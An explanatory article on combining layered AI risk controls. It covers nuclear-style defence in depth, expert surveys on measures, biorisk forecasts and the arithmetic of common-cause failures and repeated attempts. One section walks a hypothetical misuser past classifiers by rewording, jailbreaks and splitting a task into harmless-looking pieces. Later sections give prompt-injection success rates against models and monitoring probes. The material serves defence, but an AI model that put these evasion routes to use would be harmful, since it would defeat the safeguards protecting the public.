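# Combining layered AI risk controls: why experts judge no single measure sufficient and how measures complement one another

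## What layered risk control is and which measures it combines

Layered risk control guards against a hazard with several imperfect barriers, so that a harm must get past all of them before it reaches anyone. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1940s, and airlines, hospitals and computer networks rely on versions of the same idea. Developers and regulators now apply it to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into many products. The same model can summarise contracts, write software and explain biology papers. This breadth makes its dangers hard to list in advance, because knowledge of pathogens, for example, can help both vaccine researchers and attackers. Developers and regulators combine several measures because experts consulted on the question have judged no single one sufficient.

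### The basic terms

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose model as one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can integrate into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a measure can reduce risk by making the harm either less likely or less severe. The measures below include both kinds.

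The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole and spread along the chain of firms that use the model. The European Commission says the models that pose this risk are the most advanced ones at the time and any others with an equivalent impact. It adds that only a handful of companies currently develop such models and that which models qualify may change.

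"Systemic risks" has a different meaning in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by over 100 experts that governments launched after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term there for risks that follow from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market. They class a weapon built with a chatbot's help as malicious use, although it could be a systemic risk in the EU's sense.

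A measure is any technical, organisational or legal step that aims to reduce risk. The terms "controls", "mitigations" and "safeguards" also appear in the literature, mostly with the same meaning. A measure is a layer when it is one of several barriers against the same harm. Defence in depth means combining layers so that when one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all measures in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes how its members assess it. They first test whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, they apply measures, check how well those work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Bengio and colleagues think some incidents are likely despite the measures, so no one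 should expect the residual risk to be zero.

### From trenches to reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, a short public history by agency historian Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the military. In the First World War, the French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points behind it. The engineers who ran the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The last line was a shutdown device that would wreck the reactor to save the operators' lives. The exact term seems to have first appeared at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

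The NRC's one-paragraph definition, *Defense in depth*, states the rule that came out of this history. A plant needs several independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Even an excellent layer gets a backup, because engineers cannot be sure beforehand which layer will fail.

An accident in January 1961 illustrates layered risk control. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, but the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the bomb from detonating.

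Layers can also differ in kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the agency, sets out five levels. The first prevents abnormal operation through cautious design and good construction. At the second, operators and control systems detect and correct whatever still goes wrong. At the third, safety systems handle the accidents the designers planned for, and at the fourth, accident management deals with severe accidents they did not plan for. The fifth is emergency response outside the plant after radioactive material has escaped.

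This scheme gives priority to prevention because once a plant has left its normal state, its behaviour is harder to predict and measures work less reliably. The group also warned that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant while one is missing, a principle that applies well beyond reactors.

Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people in the nuclear field had not always used or defined the term "defense-in-depth" consistently. Ee and colleagues, citing the same review, report that the number of layers ranges from two to five, depending on the agency.

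### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth, the Swiss cheese model, comes from the psychologist James Reason, who began studying everyday slips in the 1970s. He once put cat food in a teapot while making tea and feeding the cat, and noticed that the mistake was not random. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how his work moved from such slips to industrial accidents. Disasters in the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger, led investigators to look beyond operators' errors to the organisations they worked in. In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a set of overlapping planes, and Reason added holes to them. In the early 1990s Rob Lee suggested depicting the planes as slices of Swiss cheese.

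Reason (2000), in *Human error*, presented the Swiss cheese image to medical readers. He wrote that defensive layers would ideally be intact, but real ones resemble slices of Swiss cheese, with many holes that keep opening and shifting. Harm results when the holes in all the slices line up. *Swiss cheese model*, a page from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The layers that guard against it include a convention for marking left and right on scans, the surgeon's signature on the correct spot when first meeting the patient, and a check of the records and the mark in the operating room.

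Reason also distinguished active errors, which people make on the spot, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that earlier decisions about training, maintenance or money left in a system. He thought safety managers should look for latent conditions because they can find these before an accident, whereas active errors are hard to predict. A rushed testing schedule at an AI company would be a latent condition.

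In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on hospital safety, the holes open and close at random, and the model emphasizes randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". This fits a tired nurse's mistakes much better than deliberate misuse of AI, because a person who wants to misuse an AI model looks for the holes and tries again after each failure.

### Cybersecurity, then AI

This is one reason why Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treat cybersecurity as a closer model than nuclear power. Nuclear plants follow a fairly small number of well-understood designs, engineers can estimate how often their hardware fails, and operators can usually reach a safe state by shutting the plant down. All of this is less true of software. Defenders of computer networks face systems that change quickly and adversaries who probe for weak points, and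 when the paper was written they had to sort through about 20,000 newly disclosed vulnerabilities a year. The US Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have recommended layered defence since the 2000s, but practitioners have never agreed on a single way to divide the layers.

Ee and colleagues see that disagreement as a sensible response to an uncertain threat. They propose checking an AI developer's defences for gaps in three ways: by the function each activity serves, the stage of development at which it happens, and the methods an attacker might use. They would start with function, where existing guidance is most detailed.

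By 2026 the idea had appeared in the closest thing the field has to a common reference, where Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures across the stages of development and deployment. In their definition, the layers are independent so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. They compare this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. Each measure fails some of the time, but together they reduce infections substantially.

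Infection control is a closer comparison to AI than a reactor is in one respect, because different people supply the different layers and no single operator runs them all. Bengio and colleagues, for example, count controls on laboratory materials among the defences against biological attack, although no AI company administers them. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a virus does not plan how to get around a mask. Bengio and colleagues also caution that defence in depth may do less for systemic risks, as they define them.

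### Six families of measure

Access controls determine who can use a model and which of its capabilities are available to them. They include know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify users' identities before they get access, and staged release, in which a small group gets the model before everyone else.

Filtering removes harmful material from a model's training data or from the requests and answers that pass between the model and its users. The usual tool for filtering requests and answers is a classifier, a second model that labels each one as allowed or harmful.

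Bug bounties are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. In AI models, a typical flaw is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

Safety drills rehearse an emergency response plan. The IAEA group explained that they are valuable for reactors because emergency measures can reduce the risk only if everyone involved, from operating staff to outside crisis teams, is ready to follow the procedures.

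Risk thresholds are levels of risk or capability, set in advance, that trigger further measures or a halt. For example, a developer might commit to tighter security and real-time monitoring if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Prohibited uses are things nobody may do with a model. Developers list them in their terms of use, and legislators can ban some of them by law.

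These families do different jobs, and the table sorts them by the main one.

| Family | Main function | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Prevent | Before a user's first request, and again if the developer closes the account |
| Filtering | Prevent and detect | During training, then at every request and answer |
| Bug bounties | Detect flaws in other measures | Before and after release |
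| Safety drills | Limit damage | Ahead of an emergency, for use during one |
| Risk thresholds | Decide whether to proceed | Before release or further training |
| Prohibited uses | Prevent, by deterrence | From release onwards, mostly through enforcement |

The sorting is rough, but it helps avoid counting the six families as six successive barriers. Only access controls and filters directly block a misuser. A bug bounty helps the developer repair those controls and filters. A threshold applies to the developer's decisions rather than to users, and a prohibition that no one enforces does little beyond stating a rule.

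Developers use other measures too, above all training a model to refuse harmful requests. Measures can partly substitute for one another. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that behaves more dependably might need fewer access restrictions.

### One misuser, layer by layer

Suppose a man with no scientific training wants a commercial chatbot's help with a biological weapon. The first layers of control are in place long before he opens an account. The developer has filtered the model's training data, so the model may contain less of the information he wants. It will still contain a good deal, because removing all the relevant biology would make the model useless for medicine, and because models can combine harmless-looking material into dangerous answers.

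The developer then tests the finished model against its risk threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer must strengthen the other layers or hold the release back. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with additional measures because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Meanwhile, outsiders working for a bug bounty look for jailbreaks, and the man cannot use any that the developer has fixed.

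Terms of use that prohibit misuse are very unlikely to stop someone who signs up for an AI model intending to misuse it, but they give the developer grounds to remove that user later. A know-your-customer (KYC) check might stop the user. If the developer reserves its most capable biology features for vetted laboratories, the user gets a less capable version.

Suppose a user asks for help with a harmful task, and a classifier blocks his question. He rewords it and gets past the classifier, but the model refuses. He then tries a jailbreak and the model begins to comply, but a second classifier blocks the answer before he can read it. So he splits the task into small questions that each look harmless, and some get through. Only a monitor that looks across many conversations has much chance of detecting the pattern. If it does, the developer can close his account.

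He may still leave with something useful. He would then need materials, and controls on their sale, which don't depend on AI, are the next obstacle. If those controls also fail, it is too late for prevention, and the developer, the health authorities and the police have to limit the damage quickly. Drills let them test their plans beforehand.

The order changes if he picks an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. He can run it on his own machine, where the developer cannot monitor his requests or close his account, and he can train it further to remove its refusals. The developer also cannot recall the model. The earlier layers that still apply are the filtering of training data, the decision at the threshold, the controls on materials and the emergency response.

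## What experts said about single measures and combinations

Nobody knows how often these layers would stop a real attacker like the man in the example, because such attempts are rare and researchers cannot stage them. Developers and regulators therefore rely a good deal on expert judgement, and much of the support for the claim that no single measure is enough comes from surveys. The most detailed survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures and then pick the best ten.

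### An earlier survey with little disagreement

A year earlier, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society to take another survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The 51 who replied approved of nearly all of its 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI is defined here as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

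On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Agreement reached 98% for seven practices, including third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws.

A regulator who can enforce only a few rules would learn little from the 2023 survey, because respondents never had to choose between practices. The survey also asked what companies should do, and a practice can be worth doing even if it reduces risk only a little. For example, nobody disagreed that companies should run KYC checks on users' identities, but when Uuk and colleagues asked whether these checks would effectively reduce particular risks, agreement ranged from 39% to 70%.

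Company staff agreed with the statements in the 2023 survey more strongly than any other group. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Their stronger agreement, even though companies would bear the costs, may be because some of the statements were based on what the companies already did or planned to do.

### How the 2024 survey worked

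Uuk and colleagues wanted answers about specific risks, so they collected measures from the literature and tried out a list of 37 at a workshop in June 2024, during a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California. Fifteen attendees rated how effective each measure would be. No measure got an "extremely effective" rating from a majority, and the attendees called for a portfolio of measures. The group was small and, coming from one AI safety conference, probably like-minded, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

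The researchers cut the list to 27 measures for the main survey and invited 303 experts. The 76 who answered included 29 specialists in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks, and 8 in critical infrastructure.

All of them, whatever their field, judged the measures against four systemic risks from the EU AI Act:

- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattacks on digital infrastructure
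- damage to democratic processes such as elections
- CBRN risks and other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

For each of 108 pairings of a measure with a risk, the experts rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce the risk. They could also answer that they did not know, or that the measure was not yet technically feasible.

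The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. The survey covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the level at which the Act treats a model as posing systemic risk. At the time, these probably included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

### Which measures the experts favoured

For each of the four risks, more than half of the measures won majority support. In the table below, the middle column gives the range across the four risks in how many experts agreed, strongly or somewhat. The last column gives the share of experts who put the measure in their top ten.

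| Measure | Agreement across the four risks | In experts' top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | 64% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 55% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 54% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 53% |
| Risk-focused company governance | 59–79% | 49% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51–78% | 45% |
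| Outside checks on a company's testing | 63–83% | 45% |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51–84% | 42% |
| Prohibited high-stakes uses | 41–61% | 46% |
| Staged release | 51–62% | 41% |
| Filtering of training data | 41–71% | 33% |
| Bug bounties | 41–64% | 32% |
| KYC checks | 39–70% | 29% |
| Restrictions on fine-tuning | 46–61% | 24% |
| Training a model to refuse | 37–51% | 17% |
| Safety drills | 34–64% | 16% |

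Uuk and colleagues named the first eight measures as priorities because experts often chose them and agreed with them across all four risks. The eight include only two of the six families of measures described earlier, risk thresholds and filtering, and the filtering covers requests and answers but not training data. Access controls, bug bounties, safety drills and prohibited uses are not among the eight.

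Staged release narrowly missed out, appearing on only one list fewer than the filtering of requests and answers. Prohibited uses appeared on more lists than either filtering or thresholds, but were left out because too few experts agreed that they would work against each risk. The low score for training a model to refuse is perhaps the most surprising, since developers rely on it so heavily.

Most of the priorities, such as audits and whistleblower policies, would not stop a misuser directly, as blocking a request or closing an account does. They make it more likely that somebody notices a weak filter, or a company ignoring one, before an attacker does.

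The three measures at the top of both the ratings and the lists work at different times. Before release, the company assesses how people could foreseeably misuse the model and tests it for dangerous capabilities, with help from specialists in the relevant field. Several experts worried that a company doing this alone would be biased, because it has an interest in releasing the model.

Third-party audits give outside auditors enough technical access to test the model themselves, for instance by training it further to see what it will then do. The experts pointed out that auditors lack standard methods, and that audits are of little use unless the auditors are independent and competent. Some added that even audits, the experts' most popular choice, may be insufficient for complex or long-term risks.

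Incident reporting can then catch problems that both missed. Companies report harms, near misses and security threats to governments or others who need to know. Many experts compared this with aviation, where such reporting has worked well. One warned that recipients could get more information than they can handle.

The experts' comments support combining measures more directly than the ratings do. Several warned against relying too much on particular technical measures and asked for a broader mix that included governance and transparency. Others preferred measures that would limit the damage from an attack, as in information security, or slow the arrival of powerful capabilities. Uuk and colleagues took the comments to mean that managing these risks would require technical, organisational and regulatory measures together, with independent oversight.

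The ratings are harder to interpret because an expert can agree that a measure "effectively reduces" a risk whether they think it removes a tenth of the risk or nine tenths. The workshop used stricter wording, and its results weakly suggest that experts can consider many measures useful without considering any one of them extremely effective, although the two groups and their scales differed.

The exact wording of the threshold measure also matters. In this survey, a third party such as a regulator sets the threshold, and the company must be ready to halt development at once if a model crosses it. A threshold set by the company itself might well have scored lower, since participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone.

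At least 91% of experts accepted each measure as technically feasible for developers to put in place. KYC checks drew the most objections, at about 9%. But only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility.

### Choosing ten measures together

Experts could approve of all 27 measures when rating them, but they could pick only ten for their top-ten lists. If everyone had picked at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists (ten divided by 27). Third-party audits were clear favourites at 64%, and safety drills were clearly unpopular at 16%. Filtering requests and answers appeared on 42% of the lists, only slightly more than expected by chance.

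Some measures ranked differently in the ratings and the lists. Prohibited uses, for example, ranked between 19th and 24th in the ratings, depending on the risk, but sixth in the lists. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts find prohibitions more effective when combined with other measures. This is plausible because a ban needs enforcement, and monitoring and identity checks help detect violations and find out who committed them.

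Results shifted in the opposite direction for restrictions on fine-tuning, which limit or monitor how customers train a model further, suggesting that these restrictions may contribute less once other measures are in place. This is also plausible, since a filter on outputs might catch some of what a retrained model produces. But Uuk and colleagues also warn that the shifts might only reflect inconsistent responses, because the survey was so complex.

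The published figures give reasons to take the warning seriously. Fine-tuning restrictions fell only slightly. They ranked 23rd in the lists, and they had already ranked 23rd for CBRN risks and 24th for critical sectors. They had ranked clearly higher only for democratic processes and, to a lesser degree, for bias.

How strongly experts agreed that a measure would work could explain part of the difference between their ratings and their choices. On critical sectors, prohibitions and risk assessments done before a model is developed each had the agreement of 61% of experts. But 33% agreed strongly about prohibitions, compared with 20% about the assessments. When the experts had to choose, 46% listed prohibitions and 34% listed the assessments.

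Fine-tuning restrictions fit the same pattern. On democratic processes, they tied at 51% with thresholds, staged release, and request and answer filtering, but fewer experts strongly agreed with them than with the other three. An expert who mildly approves of a measure will tend to leave it off a short list, however well it works with other measures.

This explanation has gaps as well. On CBRN risks, more experts agreed strongly about KYC checks than about prohibitions, yet fewer listed them.

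At least 13 experts listed prohibited uses without KYC checks, since 35 listed prohibitions and only 22 listed KYC checks. According to the survey's description of prohibited uses, enforcing them requires KYC procedures, so an expert choosing measures that support one another would want both.

Perhaps the experts thought the description of prohibitions already covered the check and did not want to waste a place on their lists. The totals cannot show whether this is why, because they count each measure separately, regardless of which others were on the same list.

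The top-ten lists are weak evidence that the measures complement one another, meaning that one tends to work where another fails. An expert might list two good measures that fail against the same attacks, in which case the second would add almost nothing. The length of the lists is no evidence either, because the question asked for ten measures, and an expert who thought two were enough still had to name eight more.

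The lists show that when experts had to set priorities, they tended to put outside scrutiny and reporting ahead of measures that act on individual users.

### Who answered and what they assumed

Only 25% of the invited experts took part, compared with 55% in the 2023 survey. People who think such measures are worthwhile may be more willing to rate them, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias is possible. Small differences also mean little with 76 respondents. For example, the number of people who put prohibited uses in their top-ten lists differs by three from the number who included the filtering of requests and answers.

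Six people, or 7.9% of the sample, came from industry. Uuk and colleagues count this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because company engineers are most likely to know how filters behave with millions of users. It is less clear whether the small industry share raised or lowered the scores. Company staff were the most approving group in 2023, so a larger share would not necessarily have lowered them.

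The sample also included few specialists in each field. All 76 experts rated the measures against CBRN risks, but only 12 specialised in CBRN. The 84% agreement that filters on requests and answers would reduce those risks therefore comes mostly from experts in other fields.

The survey results depend heavily on the assumption of good execution. Experts were told to imagine measures that companies carry out well and regulators oversee competently, so the ratings describe what a measure could achieve under favourable conditions. Real measures sometimes fail, which is why developers combine them. A rehearsal that staff treat as a formality, or an audit by a firm that hopes the company will rehire it, would achieve less than the ratings suggest.

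The survey's assumption that competent outsiders would be available may also have favoured some measures over others. Audits and incident reporting depend heavily on such outsiders, while filtering training data depends on them less because the developer can do it alone. If so, part of the lead that audits and incident reporting have comes from the survey's wording.

However, the assumption of good execution strengthens the case for combining measures. Several experts asked for a broader mix even when they could assume that measures would be carried out well, and the case for a mix can only be stronger where companies cut corners.

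### Forecasts of biological risk

Asking for probabilities avoids some of these difficulties. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the study.

Experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if LLMs reached certain levels of ability, and how it would change under different scenarios for measures against the risk.

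The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that LLMs had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical virology problems.

A measure that cancelled half of the increase in risk would still leave it at 0.9%, three times the baseline.

Forecasts can also test whether measures complement one another, which a top-ten list cannot. A researcher can ask experts to forecast the risk with one measure in place, with another, and with both. If adding the second measure hardly lowers an expert's forecast, that expert thinks the two overlap. This works only if the questions separate the measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked experts about a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations" as a package, so its results cannot show what any one measure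 adds.

These experts were forecasting epidemics rather than an AI model's behaviour, so they could also consider layers outside the model, such as DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialised companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with the DNA of dangerous organisms, and may also check who the customer is. Someone who gets past every filter on a chatbot may still need that DNA, so screening could stop them.

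Screening DNA orders works the same way whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight one. It does not stop an attacker who finds a supplier that does not screen, or whose plan needs no made-to-order DNA. But a jailbreak does not create these gaps, so screening can add protection that another filter on the same chatbot might not.

Experts' forecasts can be wrong, and one laboratory trial has allowed a partial check on them. In mid-2025 the organisation Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial of whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared the results with earlier predictions. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, came closer than experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most of those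 who had made predictions slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

Laboratory skill is only one step towards an outbreak, and the participants predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. The trial tested how much chatbots add to people's abilities, but did not test how much any risk control reduces them. Still, specialists who misjudge how much a chatbot helps people in the laboratory could also misjudge how much a filter hinders them. Nobody can check the ratings from the 2024 survey against trial results, because experts who agreed that a measure would be effective did not predict a number.

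## How to calculate what several layers achieve together

A developer can calculate how much risk remains with several layers in place from how often each layer fails and how often the layers fail together. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in finding realistic numbers.

### Independent layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, so that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third. The chance that an attack gets through everything is the product of the three miss rates:

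0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

This multiplication rule is the main attraction of layering. A developer who cannot build one filter that catches 99.9% of attacks may still be able to build three that each catch 90%, and a fourth would cut the number of attacks that get through by another factor of ten.

The rule goes wrong when layers miss the same attacks. Suppose two filters each miss ten of 100 attacks. If they fail independently, about one attack should get past both. If they miss the same ten, all ten get through and the second filter adds nothing. If they miss entirely different attacks, none get through. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks can therefore let through anything from 0% to 10% when combined, and they complement each other when that figure is close to 0%.

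The combined miss rate of two layers is always the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the attacks that got past the first. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 includes figures that allow a rough calculation of this kind. They come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without "probes" that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it.

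With Opus 5 in extended-thinking mode, the probes lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%, so they missed about a third of the attacks that would have fooled the model. With Claude Mythos 5, they lowered it only from 0.45% to 0.41%, missing about nine in ten. Each percentage represents a few dozen successes at most, so the estimates are imprecise. Still, a developer who measured the probes' miss rate once and multiplied it by each model's own failure rate would not have seen this difference.

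### Failures with a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several layers fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of having backups. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem and date the first guideline for modeling it to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A fraction, β (beta), comes from a cause that defeats all the layers at once, and the rest are independent. If each of n layers fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

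βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a shared cause defeats every layer, and the second is the chance that all n layers fail separately on the same attack. With a miss rate of 10% and a β of one tenth, the shared cause lets through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks. Each layer also misses 9% of attacks for independent reasons, and three layers all miss the same attack this way in 0.09³, or about 0.07%, of cases. The total is about 1.07%, over ten times the 0.1% given by the multiplication rule.

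| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The fourth layer barely helps, and adding more layers would never bring the share of attacks that get through below 1%. Halving β to one twentieth would help much more, since about 0.59% of attacks would then get through three layers. A developer who already has three layers should therefore usually look for what those layers have in common before building a fourth of the same kind.

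The model is crude because it assumes that the layers are equally good and that a shared cause always defeats all of them. In practice, a cause might defeat only two layers out of three. Nuclear engineers have developed finer methods, and the US regulator had a long manual on the subject by 1989, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, by Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues. These methods depend on records of equipment failing together, which reactor operators have collected for decades.

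The 1% applies only to attacks that arrive at random, some of which happen to hit the shared weakness. A deliberate attacker who has found that weakness will use it every time, and the layers will give no protection against him.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Engineers once hoped that programs written by people working apart would fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should rarely be wrong. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control parts of its wings.

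*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the classic test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

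The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Similar teaching does not explain this, because every shared fault the researchers analysed appeared in programs from both universities. One fault concerned three points on a straight line. These form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently will make mistakes in the same places.

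The multiplication rule fails when some attacks are harder than others for both layers to catch, even if the layers have no part in common. If two filters each miss 1% of ordinary attacks and 91% of unusually clever ones, and one attack in ten is clever, then each filter misses 10% of attacks overall. By the rule, 1% should get past both, but the real figure is about 8.3%, nearly all of it clever attacks.

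Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, who supported N-version programming, objected strongly that the experiment had used casual methods, small programs and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted for use, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

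*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA papers did not report how often that happened. The reply adds that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had since collected this kind of data and also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that study.

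Knight and Leveson had the stronger case that independence cannot be taken for granted. But they never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their data, a single program failed in about 0.07% of cases on average, while a group of three voting together failed in about 0.004%. That is roughly an 18-fold improvement, compared with about 640-fold if the programs had failed independently.

Years later, Michael Lyu, another of the critics, and his colleagues Cai and Vouk still described the wider question as "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The question has also become practical again, because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with this.

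It is uncertain how far the result applies to layers of AI risk control. A filter and an identity check probably share fewer weaknesses than the students' programs did, because the programs all did the same job. However, the programs were tested on random cases, not on ones chosen by an attacker to defeat them.

### Repeated attempts

All of these figures describe one attempt, but an attacker can usually make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

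1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three independent layers together let through 0.1% of attacks, an attacker who tries 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance reaches 50% after about 700 tries. With the shared cause of failure included, each try succeeds about 1.07% of the time, and the chance reaches 50% after about 65 tries.

Real success rates have often been far higher than 0.1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compiled developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 and concluded that prompt-injection attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 6.7% chance of succeeding.

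Newer models do much better, at least on the tests that developers and security companies now use. Anthropic estimated an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison, covered in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against the worst, an open-weight model from Nvidia.

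These tests differ from the ones behind the 2025 figure, so the drop from a half to about 2% reflects both better defences and different attacks. The results also depend heavily on how persistent the attacker is. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, where the attacker had 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios when Opus 5 was tested without probes.

Some developers report success rates for both one attempt and several, which makes it possible to check the formula. In this table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic.

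| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overstates the attacker's chances in every row, likely because some scenarios are harder than others here too. Suppose attempts succeed 9.4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, as for Opus 4.5, but success levels off at 50% however many attempts the attacker makes.

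Uneven difficulty hurts the defender when layers are stacked but helps when an attacker keeps trying the same thing. It helps less than it seems to, because an attacker who is free to choose will move on to an easier target. The attacker may also learn from each failure, in which case the formula understates the chance of success. The Gray Swan comparison found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

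### A filter, a ban and an identity check

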